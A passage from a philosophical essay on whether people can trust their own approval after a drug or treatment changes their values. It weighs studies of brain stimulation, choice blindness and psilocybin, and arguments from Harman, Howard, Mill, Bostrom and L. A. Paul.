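These students had changed their minds about only one political issue, and after hearing arguments. Still, if a person can forget her former opinion in a couple of weeks, someone whose values shifted gradually might well believe that she had always held the new ones, and so see no point in going back. Memories of actions should be harder to revise, particularly when other people share them.

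Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, gave personality questionnaires to 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Relatives also rated the patients on a questionnaire about acting without forethought. The relatives' ratings rose significantly, but the patients' own ratings did not. The researchers suggest that the patients had become less aware of their own behaviour. However, only 20 patients and 17 relatives completed that questionnaire both times, and the patients' and relatives' ratings did not differ significantly from each other. The patients did report some other changes, including a drop in persistence.

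Patients and their relatives disagreed more sharply in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 17 patients with stimulators, and a close relative of each, how the patient's personality had changed since treatment began. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, a trait that includes helpfulness and sympathy. The relatives tended to report the opposite, and the difference was statistically significant.

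This is close to what a sceptic would fear about Ana, that she would believe she had become kinder while her family saw her becoming less kind. The relatives could be wrong. A patient who can move again may be more assertive, and a spouse used to looking after him might mistake that for disagreeableness. On most traits, though, patients and relatives broadly agreed. Twelve patients and 13 relatives reported that the patient had become less outgoing, and 11 patients said they had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. So most of these patients noticed changes, including unwelcome ones. Everyone was looking back over several years of a progressive disease, and the study cannot separate the effects of the stimulator from those of the illness.

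### Defending an answer one never gave

Some people will approve of a change in their moral opinions that never took place. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and had them fill in a survey on a clipboard. About half rated their agreement with 12 general moral principles, and the rest with 12 statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The scale ran from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

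The clipboard used a conjuring trick to reverse some of the statements. These statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When the participant turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the board and uncovered reversed versions of the same statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now found the same high rating beside a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenters asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

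Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the statement. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Independent raters, who did not know which answers had been switched, judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. Participants missed reversals even on questions where they had a clear opinion. The undetected reversals moved their positions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and about a third of reversals went undetected even when participants had chosen a 1 or a 9. People who said that they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at detecting the reversals.

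Nobody had altered these people's values. They saw what looked like a record of their own opinion and supplied reasons for it. If Ana's doctor told her that the drug had made her impartial, she might likewise defend impartiality eloquently because she believed it was now her view, even if the drug had done very little. Her eloquence would therefore be weak evidence that her values had changed.

The effect probably has limits. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had given a more extreme answer, and politically active people were better at spotting reversals on current issues than on abstract principles. A parent also knows her devotion to her children far better than her opinion on surveillance, so secretly reversing her answers probably wouldn't persuade her that she wasn't devoted to them.

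It is also unclear how long such switched opinions last. Hall and colleagues speculate that some might have persisted if they had not explained the trick to participants at the end. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that in earlier experiments people even came to like an option more after experimenters secretly gave it to them in place of the one they had chosen, but these experiments measured the effect only seconds later.

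### Preferring things as they are

Some people will turn down an offer to change their lives whichever life they are living. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this with a variation on Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that could give a person any experiences they wanted. Most people say they would not plug in, and philosophers often take this to mean that people value contact with reality as well as pleasant experience.

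In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), De Brigard reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they could now leave it. About half of those told nothing about the life outside said they would stay. A large majority said so when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and about half did when told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered most to people, many more should have chosen to leave. De Brigard concluded that people's answers partly reflect a preference for the life they already know.

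This preference could make Ana decline the drug today and the antidote next year, without her values deciding either choice. But it isn't necessarily irrational. A person in De Brigard's story might stay because of her friends, much as Cohen would keep the statue he has even if he could have a better one. Also, the students only imagined choosing, and their values had not been altered.

People also seem especially reluctant to change traits they see as fundamental to who they are, such as kindness. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin found that young, healthy people were much less willing to take a drug to enhance these traits than to enhance traits such as memory. Similarly, according to a 2025 review, *Deep Brain Stimulation*, patients considering the operation are often concerned about unwanted changes.

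But the reluctance that Riis and colleagues found depended on how the drug was described. When an advertisement said the drug enabled people to be who they were, instead of turning them into something more, people were as interested in changing fundamental traits as in changing others. So people might refuse Ana's drug if a doctor called it a new personality, but accept it if the doctor called it a way to express the concern for others that they already had. They might also respond differently to the antidote if a doctor offered to "restore the real you" than if the doctor offered to "take away your concern for strangers".

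### Psychedelics

Psychedelic drugs are the best current candidates for changing healthy people's values with a single dose. In *The phenomenology of psilocybin* (2025), people who had taken psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, described becoming less materialistic and more empathetic. One reported moving towards a vegan diet. Others said the experience had strengthened values they already had.

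*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial in which 89 healthy volunteers took 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg of psilocybin or a placebo. Eight days and 85 days later, the volunteers rated how much various values had changed since the session, on a scale from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). On day 85, the average rating for concern for others was 0.66 in the 25 mg group, 0.53 in the 10 mg group and 0.15 in the placebo group. Both psilocybin groups also reported greater self-acceptance and appreciation of life.

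People who took psilocybin said that they had come to care more about others, but the rest of the trial casts doubt on whether this was a lasting change in moral concern. The volunteers also completed questionnaires on personality, empathy and social responsibility before and after the session, and the psilocybin groups' results did not differ significantly from the placebo group's.

The mismatch has several possible explanations. The drug may have changed something that the other questionnaires were too crude to detect. Or the volunteers may have reported a change in their values because they expected one, since most of them could surely tell whether they had taken a psychedelic. They may also have remembered themselves as more selfish than they were, and so been grateful for an improvement that had not happened. That would be the opposite of the error made by Goethals and Reckman's students,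 who underestimated how much they had changed.

Outside the laboratory, the changes also look small. Volkmann, Seitz and colleagues (2026), in *Personality changes following first-time psychedelic use in college students in Germany*, followed students in Berlin for a year and compared 102 who first took a psychedelic during that year with 1,066 who never took one. The new users became slightly more open to experience and slightly less conscientious than the others, each by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for testing five traits. The new users' personality changes also did not clearly differ from those of 24 students who had tried some other illegal drug for the first time, although that group was too small to rule out a difference.

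Patients with depression show larger changes. *Catalyst for change*, a review of how psilocybin might relieve depression, describes a trial in which patients who took psilocybin became less neurotic and more agreeable, and these changes were still present after six months. The changes did not differ significantly from those in patients who took escitalopram, an ordinary antidepressant, so recovery from depression may account for much of the change in both groups.

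None of these studies offered participants a chance to reverse the change, so they cannot show whether anyone would have refused. A volunteer who says he is glad to care more about other people has not had to choose between his new outlook and his old one.

### Telling the explanations apart

Brain stimulation allows a more direct test, because doctors can ask a patient the same question with the stimulator on and with it off. Meier and D'Sa propose doing this for important medical decisions. They distinguish between two possibilities: the device might remove or restore the patient's capacity to decide, or it might leave that capacity intact and change what the patient chooses. Capacity here means the ability to understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a choice.

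The manic Parkinson's patient had lost his decision-making capacity under stimulation, but stimulation can also change a patient's preferences without impairing their understanding. Meier and D'Sa illustrate this with an imaginary patient, Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, she is in low spirits and prefers a simple operation that will leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels more confident and prefers a harder operation that might remove it. She fully understands both options in each state.

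If a patient wants to keep her stimulator on only when it has taken away her capacity to decide, impaired insight is the likely explanation. If she has capacity whether it is on or off but answers differently, the stimulation has changed what she wants, though perhaps not her values. Ruth may care about the length and quality of her life as much as before and only be more pessimistic about her chances.

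The other explanations need different tests. A patient's memory can be checked against something she wrote before the change. A recording would be better, since a doctored page easily fooled Hall and colleagues' participants. Relatives can say whether she has become kinder or only thinks so. To control for a preference for the status quo, doctors could vary whether the stimulation stays on or off if the patient does nothing. A patient who accepts the default both times has shown little more than a preference for defaults.

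Ana's doctor could run a version of this, though it would take longer. Before the first dose, Ana would record herself explaining what she cares about and why. After a year on the drug, she would watch the recording, hear from her husband and children, and then spend some months on the antidote before deciding. She would have to agree to the antidote in advance, because by then she might see no reason to take it.

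Suppose Ana still wants the drug while she is on it but is relieved to be free of it while she is on the antidote, and that her memory is accurate and her judgement sound both times. Her doctor could then be fairly confident that the drug had changed her values, but he would need some other reason to prefer one of her answers.

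## What later approval proves about the change

Someone who wants Ana to take her drug could argue that she should because, if she takes it, she will be glad she did.

People reason like this all the time, often rightly. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a philosophy paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and this helped her see that she ought to work. But the same reasoning can also lead to conclusions that hardly anyone would accept.

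### Glad later, wrong now

In one of Harman's cases, a couple's baby, Stevie, is deaf. A cochlear implant would let him understand speech and learn to talk. Without it, he will very likely grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose friendships, interests and strengths owe a great deal to his deafness. Neither he nor his parents, who will love him as he is, will wish he had become somebody else. So if his parents refuse the implant, they will be glad they did.

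A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby now instead of waiting until she is grown up. She would love the child and never wish he didn't exist, so she would be glad she had not waited.

The case most like Ana's involves joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. The recruit doesn't mind being a little lazy and timid now, and she likes challenging authority. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and would also make her value those traits. Once she had changed, she would be glad she joined.

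Harman thinks the reasoning is bad in all three cases, though she admits this is less obvious in the army case. Her view of Stevie's case is the most disputed. She thinks his parents should choose the implant because deafness closes off more than it offers, but many deaf people reject that claim.

In some other cases, later gladness is no guide because it would be a mistake. A drug might warp someone's perceptions so badly that she makes ruinous choices and is delighted with them. An explorer might know in advance that she will come across misleading evidence and return convinced of a great discovery. But Stevie's parents will not be deceived about anything, and it is reasonable to love one's son as he is.

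So why does the argument fail for them? Harman looks for a principle that would make it work and proposes one that she calls Reflection for Desires. Suppose a person reasonably expects that she will later prefer something, that this preference will be reasonable, and that she will then be no worse placed to know the facts or to judge what is valuable. According to the principle, she should prefer it now. (Strictly, it applies only once she has settled on a choice, since otherwise she could not predict that she will be glad of it.)

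The principle is appealing because it resembles one about beliefs. If I know that tomorrow, with better information, I will reasonably be 80% confident that a bridge is safe, then it seems I should be 80% confident today, because my later self is in effect an expert. This makes sense for beliefs because they are all supposed to be true, and whether the bridge is safe does not depend on who is judging it.

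Harman argues that preferences are different, because which preferences are reasonable depends partly on whom one loves. When Stevie is twenty, his parents will love a particular young man whom deafness helped to form, so it will be reasonable for them to be glad that he never had the implant. While Stevie is a baby, that young man does not exist yet, so his parents cannot refuse the implant out of love for him, just as the girl cannot have a baby now out of love for a child she has not conceived. Their later preference is reasonable once they have it, but it would not have been reasonable at the time of the choice, so Reflection for Desires is false.

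Harman argues that the principle can't be saved by saying that love distorts the parents' judgement, because they may see clearly that things would have gone better with the implant, for Stevie as well as for themselves, and still not want a different son. As with Cohen's statue, a person can reasonably want to keep what she has while admitting that something better was possible.

Other philosophers accept that people can reasonably be glad of a choice they should not have made, but explain it differently. Kieran Setiya (2014), in *The Ethics of Existence*, thinks that a parent should often affirm an ill-advised decision to have a child because the child's existence matters morally, not because of love or attachment. Camil Golub (2019), in *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes*, explains it by people's attachments and the part their history plays in who they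 are. On any of these accounts, the mother can be right to be glad even though she would have been right to wait when she was a girl.

Ana's later gladness would come from judging by a new standard, and perhaps from being unable to see herself in a woman who spends nearly everything on her own household, more than from loving someone new. Harman's list of things that undermine "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning includes this inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been, along with attachment, misleading evidence and unreasonableness.

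She does not reject the reasoning altogether. In the case of the paper, she would be glad she had worked because working really was the better choice, so her gladness was evidence that it was better. Ana needs to ask whether her own gladness would likewise depend on the drug having made her better, or whether she would feel just as glad if it had made her worse.

### When either choice would please

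Stevie's parents would also be glad if they chose the implant. He would grow up hearing speech, they would love the young man he became, and nobody in the family would wish he had grown up deaf instead. The argument therefore supports both refusing the implant and accepting it. It also supports both of Ana's options, since she will be content whether she takes the drug or declines it. Because the choices in each case are incompatible, the argument must be flawed.

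Harman argues that people can choose badly even when they would be glad of either choice. A girl who has a baby at fourteen will be glad she did. If she instead waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad she waited, because otherwise that child would not exist. Having a baby at fourteen is still a bad idea.

How glad a person would be after each choice doesn't show which choice is better. Harman imagines a woman, Mary, who has four children and a career and is only just managing. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. But if Mary had the child, she would find the thought of his not existing unbearable, while if she decided against it, she would feel only mild satisfaction at having been sensible. If the strength of her later feelings settled the question, she should have the baby. The same rule would favour taking any drug that made people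 enthusiastic, including about the drug itself.

In *Transforming Others*, Dana Howard (2015) applies the argument to decisions people make for someone else, where "you'll be glad I did it" is supposed to show that the treatment is permissible. One of her cases, taken from the journalist A. J. Liebling, is an old clown from the Fratellini family who went on French television to explain why good young clowns had become so rare. He said that when he was a boy his father, bless him, had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and that some people would now take a poor view of that.

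Nearly everyone does disapprove of it, but the clown seems to have been sincerely grateful, and his father might have predicted this. Howard wants to explain the father's mistake without assuming that a comical walk is worse than an ordinary one, since the father would not accept that. She argues that he considered his son's attitude to only one of the options. He should have asked how the boy would feel about each option, and whether each attitude would be trustworthy.

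If the father breaks the boy's legs, he deliberately leaves him with few options besides being a clown. People with few options often talk themselves into liking what is left. The philosopher Jon Elster called these adaptive preferences. The father therefore could not tell whether his son's future gratitude would be real endorsement or a way of coping. If he leaves the legs alone, his son will probably be glad of that too, and the father will not have the same doubt about it. The father can see that the comparison favours leaving them alone, however much he loves clowning.

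Under Howard's general rule, future attitudes support an action if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would also reasonably have regretted the alternative. Harman's choice to work on her paper passes, since she would have regretted going to the film. If the alternative had been an evening with an old friend, she would have been glad either way, and could not have judged from her gladness which was better. Howard expects that Stevie, too, would reasonably be glad either way, though that doesn't make the two options equally good. Howard does not share Harman's view that deafness is worse, and she concludes that his parents have to decide on other grounds.

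This is an improvement for cases like Ana's, because the drug can produce only half of the evidence. It may guarantee that she is glad if she takes it, but it can't affect whether she would regret declining it, since in that case she would never have taken it. Suppose she believes that she ought to give more to strangers, declines the drug, and then spends ten years feeling ashamed of how little she gave. Her regret would be some evidence in favor of taking the drug, since it would come from the values she has now. In the original example, however, Ana would look back on an 8 with satisfaction, so Howard's rule gives her no reason to take the drug.

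Ana's later approval is probably not adaptive in the same way as the clown's. The clown could not undo the breaking of his legs, so he had a motive to accept it. Ana can take her doctor's antidote and return to her old life whenever she likes. But this removes only one reason for distrusting her approval. She is not consoling herself for losing her old outlook, because she no longer wants it.

Howard also separates being glad of a result from endorsing the decision that led to it. Suppose a father bets his child's small college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child is pleased with the money but may still think his father was foolish to bet it. Ana could likewise say that she is happy with the drug's effects but that taking it was reckless. Anyone who asks whether she approves should find out whether she means the effects or the decision.

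### How far approval shifts the odds

How much approval proves depends on how often people approve of changes that made them worse. Some invented figures show how this works.

Suppose that drugs of a certain kind are as likely to make a person morally worse as better. Suppose also that 95% of the people they improve later approve, and so do 90% of the people they make worse. If 1,000 people take such drugs, 500 get better and 500 get worse. Of those who get better, 475 approve. Of those who get worse, 450 approve. So 925 people approve, and only 475 of them, or about 51%, have improved. In the usual form of Bayes's rule:

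P(improved, given approval) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

Before hearing from Ana, her friend thought there was a 50% chance that the drug had improved her. After she tells him that taking it was the best decision of her life, he should think the chance is 51%.

Now suppose only 30% of the people who get worse approve. Then 150 of them approve, along with the same 475 of those who get better, so the chance that someone who approves has improved rises to 76%. The table also gives the figures for people who disapprove.

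| Share of worsened people who approve | Chance of improvement if the person approves | Chance of improvement if the person disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 30% | 76% | 7% |

When nearly everyone approves of a change, disapproval is rarer and more informative. In the first row, approval moves the estimate by about one point and disapproval by 17. If Ana told her friend that the drug had been a mistake, even though it gave her values that ought to make her approve of it, he should take her seriously.

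The result also depends on the starting odds, and even odds are generous if most ways of tampering with someone's values would do harm. If only one drug in five improved people, the chance that someone who approved had improved would be 21% with the 90% rate and 44% with the 30% rate. In both cases, a person who approved would be more likely to have got worse than better.

Nobody knows how often people approve of good and bad changes to their values, and the rates must vary with the kind of change. Some patients were troubled that an antidepressant had made them care less about others, so a harmful change does not always win approval. But when changes are rationally irreversible, people will approve of bad ones almost as often as good ones.

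When many people approve of the same drug after taking it, their approvals provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they are not independent. If the drug works by giving people values that favour it, it will do this to all 20 people in a group of 20, so approvals after the first few add little. Treating all 20 approvals as independent, with the 95% and 90% rates, would wrongly raise the chance that the drug improves people from 50% to about 75%. Approvals from 20 people who took unrelated drugs would be separate pieces of evidence, but each would be about a different drug. If a company kept adjusting its formula until customers were satisfied, their approval would be even weaker evidence, because the company would be selecting for approval directly.

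These sums also assume that there is a fact about whether Ana improved that does not depend on her approval. A commenter on gwern's LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism* quotes a comparison by the philosopher David Enoch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, every reading would be correct and the battery would not matter. Similarly, asking whether Ana is well placed to judge makes sense only if she could be wrong.

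Some people will deny that she could. Agar thinks there is no neutral standard, and on his view Ana's approval shows only that the change suits her later values. Others think a good life is simply one in which a person gets what she wants. Harman notes that on that kind of view, a satisfied desire helps to make a choice good rather than merely indicating that it was. The argument for the drug would still fail on this view, because Ana also gets what she wants if she declines it.

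In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), the philosopher David Christensen had earlier used an imaginary drug to argue against the principle that people should adopt the beliefs they expect to have. The drug makes people confident that they can fly. Someone who knows he has just taken it can predict that he will soon be sure he can fly, but obviously he should not be sure of it now. In terms of the calculation, the drug produces the belief at the same rate in people who can fly and people who can't, so the belief is no evidence that he can fly.

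A defender of the principle can answer that the drug puts him in a worse position to judge, and Harman's versions make an exception for that. The answer works because everyone already knows that people cannot fly, and anyone who doubted it could test him from a low wall. It doesn't settle Ana's case, because she and her husband disagree about whether her drug has made her a worse judge or a better one.

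### The case for trusting the changed person

Although the changed person's judgment of the change has seemed unreliable so far, she knows, unlike her earlier self, what it is like to live with the new values.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed deciding which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is better. Mill used the test to defend the pleasures of the intellect. He gave no weight to the opinion of a fool who is content with his own life and thinks little of Socrates's, because fools "only know their own side of the question".

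By this test Ana should listen to her later self, who will have lived both ways after a year on the drug. For now, she is only guessing that she would hate to see her children as two people among billions. She might find that they still delight her and that the change feels like having many more people to care about. Tess, the patient who asked to go back on Prozac, also qualifies as a judge because she had lived both on and off it.

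Nick Bostrom takes the argument a step further in a letter published in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value, which holds, roughly, that something is a value for you if you would desire to desire it, were you perfectly acquainted with it. Human minds may be too limited to become well acquainted with some things. Some of these could still be values for us, since what counts is how we *would* respond if we knew them well enough. Bostrom infers that many people may have reasons, from their present standpoint, to develop greater capacities.

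If Bostrom is right, the changed person's approval can be evidence about the earlier person's values. Someone who loves music but cannot follow a fugue might be overjoyed when training or a drug enables her to hear the separate voices. She always wanted to hear what was in the music, so it would be odd to object that she is judging fugues by her new standards. Ana's drug might be like this. Perhaps she already believes that strangers are as real as her children but has never managed to feel it, and the drug would let her.

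This seems to me the best argument for trusting a changed judge, and for some changes it is a good one.

It depends, though, on the person gaining an ability without losing another that she needs for the comparison. Andrés Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, argues that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that it is a better state than the present one, and he finds Bostrom's case for this deficient. Lewis's theory does not supply the missing argument by itself. Under that theory, a thing is a value for us if we would respond to it in a certain way, but the theory does not show that we would.

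Mill's test has a related difficulty. Ana on the drug remembers putting her daughter first, but she may no longer feel why it mattered, so she may be poorly placed to compare her old values with her new ones. Mill knew that some people give up higher pleasures for lower ones after experiencing both, but he argued that their choice did not count because they had usually lost the capacity for the higher kind. Ana's husband could likewise argue that her approval does not count because she has lost the capacity for a parent's special love. Deciding whether he is right requires already knowing which capacities are worth having.

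### Can one judge compare both lives?

A version of Mill's judge appears in more recent "full information" accounts of well-being, on which what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully understood every life open to her, including how each would feel from the inside. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that this approach is unworkable.

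His objection, as gwern reconstructs it, is about how anyone could acquire the information. One possible judge lives each life in turn and remembers them all. But someone who remembers a dozen other lives cannot experience a sheltered life as a sheltered person does. The other possible judge forgets each life before starting the next. She experiences each life properly, but she forms an opinion within each, and these opinions may conflict. It is unclear what would then combine them into the single verdict needed.

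If Ana alternated between the drug and the antidote and remembered everything, her memories would influence her judgment at each stage. If she also took something to erase her memory each time, she would repeat the two results in her table, a preference for life without the drug and a preference for life with it.

Connie Rosati raised a similar problem a year later, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). In a review of her article, Kurt Norlin (1995) explains it with ice cream. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach can try both, because her tastes will be the same whichever she eats. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is different, because she is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. She would need to be a different sort of person to appreciate each life fully. To appreciate both,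 she would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such a judge leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. In gwern's view, Sobel's argument asks too much because it requires a judge who never makes a mistake, a standard that no way of making moral decisions could meet. A reader of gwern's post adds that he can easily tell that a day spent with a good book is better than a day spent being beaten up by angry baboons. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis that gwern summarises, suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise.

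These replies refute the claim that nobody can ever compare two lives. Anyone can recognise what is bad about the baboons, whatever else she values. Ana's two lives are harder to compare, because they differ in the sensibility she would use to compare them. Another of gwern's readers suggests that two lives may be incomparable when some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one and some the other. That may be true of Ana's lives. If so, neither her approval nor her regret could show that one life was better overall, though either could still show something about particular features of that life.

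Rosati's second complaint is that a person may not care what her fully informed self wants. Someone who lacks empathy might not care about the wishes of an adviser who has it. Norlin compares this to a person who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself adores it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* states the underlying intuition that the goals by which we measure the success of someone's life must not be completely alien to her own.

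Gerald Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's present motives include ideals about what sort of person to be, and these can conflict with her other motives. If a man without much empathy wishes he had more, the empathetic adviser's opinion is not alien to him. The reply applies to Ana only if she already wishes she were more impartial, which would give her a reason to care what her impartial self would think. If she believes that parents *should* put their children first, she has no more reason to consult that self than the chocolate-hater has to order the pie.

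### The earlier self is not neutral either

Ana's later approval is suspect because the drug gave her the values behind it. But her present disapproval also comes from values she did not choose, such as putting her family first. If she had grown up in a commune that raised its children collectively, she might find the drug unremarkable.

Howard makes this point in answer to John Rawls, who imagined a psychiatrist deciding whether to use shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical beliefs. The patient may later endorse both her new beliefs and the treatment, but Rawls thought this irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard understands his concern. If we ask the psychiatrist why the patient will be glad, he can only say, "Because I treated her", which explains her gladness but doesn't justify it. But she thinks Rawls dismissed the patient's endorsement too quickly. If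 the patient develops new views over time and can give independent reasons for them, their origin in a treatment does not discredit them. All our values have causes, and parents shape their children's values without consent.

The causes of Ana's present values may not be especially trustworthy. If Persson and Savulescu are right that people's narrow concern for those close to them is left over from life in small groups, Ana would have it whether or not it was morally correct. A devoted mother will object to a drug that weakens her special devotion almost as often when the result would be an improvement as when it would be a moral disaster, so Ana's objection hardly shifts the odds either. The segregationist's objection to civil rights reform, however sincere, was no better evidence.

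The two selves still differ in how well their values have been tested. Ana has lived with her present values for decades. She has had many chances to notice if they led her to do things she was ashamed of, and some of them have probably changed as a result. The values the drug would give her would be untested at first. After ten years they might have been tested a good deal, so her approval then should count for more than her approval in the first week, provided the drug has left her able to change her mind.

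But values are not sound just because someone has held them for a long time, since people can defend a prejudice all their lives. If both verdicts largely result from the values behind them, her friend should give little weight to the fact that one Ana approves and the other does not. He should look for evidence that would probably be different if the drug had made her worse.

### Checks that do not depend on the new values

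In his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men known as judges of wine. One tastes wine from a cask and says it is good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other agrees that it is good but tastes iron. Everyone laughs at them until they empty the cask and find an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

If a drug really makes people more perceptive about others, people who haven't taken it should be able to check some of what they notice. Ana might notice that a colleague is in distress before anyone else does, and the colleague could confirm it. She might predict more accurately which charity will help people most, and the results would show whether she was right. This would support her claim to see something that others miss. But a torturer may also be very good at noticing distress, so it would not prove that she gives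 what she sees the right weight.

Another check is to judge Ana by the standards she accepts both before and after the change. She will probably still think that lying is wrong, that she should keep her promises and that no child should go hungry. If she starts deceiving her husband about money, or forgets to collect her children from school, she has become worse in those respects by both her old standards and her new ones, however enthusiastic she is about the drug. If she stays honest and reliable, and her children are thriving, one of the main fears about the drug was unfounded.

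A check like this can provide much stronger evidence than approval does. Suppose that 80% of the people whom a drug improves would pass the check, and 40% of those whom it makes worse. Passing then raises the chance of improvement from 50% to 67%. If the person also approves, at the earlier rates of 95% and 90%, the chance rises only to 68%, assuming that approving is independent of passing within each group.

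Shared standards cannot settle whether Ana should weigh strangers as heavily as her children, because that is what her two selves disagree about. And if the drug changed most of her standards, the two selves would share few of them, just as a pod person and his earlier self might agree about little besides arithmetic.

Even where standards differ, the changed person can give reasons for people who have not taken the drug to consider. Suppose Ana argues that if she gave away a tenth of her income, her children would lose little and several strangers would keep their sight. Her friend can check the figures and judge whether the argument is sound. If it persuades him and he has not taken the drug, then the drug is not what makes it persuasive. Bostrom says that the reasons for enhancement are available from our present standpoint, which implies that such persuasion should sometimes be possible.

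It does not matter much whether those reasons actually moved Ana. The people Hall and colleagues tricked into defending the opposite of their own opinions could still have given good arguments. How she persuades her friend matters more. If the drug has also made her more charming or a far better debater, she might persuade him even if she is wrong, so he should read her argument in writing and show it to someone who disagrees.

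Failure to persuade is weaker evidence than success. A six-year-old would not accept an adult's reasons for preferring conversation to toy trains, but the adult might still be right. Ana could claim that her friend is like the six-year-old, but this counts in her favour only if she has something else to support it. Anyone with strange new values could claim the same, including someone a drug had made cruel.

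It would also help to find people who came to weigh strangers' interests very heavily without the drug, after years of reading, argument or work abroad. If they hold up well by the standards that Ana's two selves share, and can explain their outlook to those who lack it, then her new values have support that does not come from the drug. Her friend should look equally hard for people who moved from impartiality towards putting their families first, and ask what changed their minds. He will certainly find some. People who have never taken any drug disagree about how much a parent may favour her own children, so he may finish fairly sure that Ana is honest, perceptive and kind, and still not know whether she was right to miss her daughter's birthday.

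## Deciding beforehand when the decision will change one's standards

Ana's friend can watch how she behaves on the drug, but Ana has to decide before taking it. The textbook advice is to estimate how good each possible outcome would be, multiply that by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some of the biggest choices, people cannot follow this advice in the way they naturally try to, because they do not know what the changed life would be like or whether their present or future preferences should settle how good it is.

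### Advice from vampires

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. The bite is quick and painless, and modern vampires drink only the blood of cows and chickens. All your friends, who used to have interests and opinions much like yours, have already converted and urge you to join them. "I'd never go back, even if I could," they say, but they can't explain why to a human.

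People who had already taken Ana's drug would presumably talk in the same way. Paul thinks relying on the vampires' word alone would be suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Imagining the life yourself does not help either, since you can't know what it is like until you live it.

Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014) explains this ignorance with a breakfast menu in Thailand. A traveller can order pineapple, which she likes, or durian, which she has never tried. Some people call durian the king of fruits, and others compare eating it to kissing a dead rat. She is certain that she will taste durian if she orders it, but she doesn't know what the taste will be worth to her. A gambler, by contrast, knows what winning £100 would be worth to him but not how likely he is to win.

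Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and also changes her core preferences. Someone who has never eaten durian can just try it at breakfast, because little depends on the choice. Becoming a vampire matters more because it would also change what she wants. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Prospective parents imagine holding a baby, but they will be changed by their attachment to a particular child they have not met.

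Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out several of their replies. One is that someone who helped raise a much younger brother already knows a good deal about being a parent. Amy Kind thinks a person who is imaginative enough could picture parenthood by building up gradually from babysitting. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa describe a mystery box that delights everyone who looks inside. Looking seems perfectly rational, even though nobody can say what the experience is like.

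Paul answers that a person who decides on those grounds is no longer choosing by what the experience would be like for her. She is relying on how other people value it, and Paul thinks an authentic choice about one's own life should rest on one's own values.

The mystery box seems a good reply for durian, since people often try unfamiliar things on recommendation. It works because the people who look in the box and are delighted still judge by their old standards. If the box also gave them a taste for whatever was in it, their delight would be a much weaker recommendation. Better information can therefore reduce the first of Paul's difficulties without reducing the conflict between preferences.

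Even the information may be hard to use. Suppose 80% of the people who have taken Ana's drug are thriving, but only 30% of those with young children are. Ana would be wrong to give herself an 80% chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports Sarah Moss's argument that a person can rely on a figure like this only if she can rule out belonging to a group it doesn't apply to. With a new drug, perhaps nobody knows yet which groups those are.

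### When the decision replaces the judge

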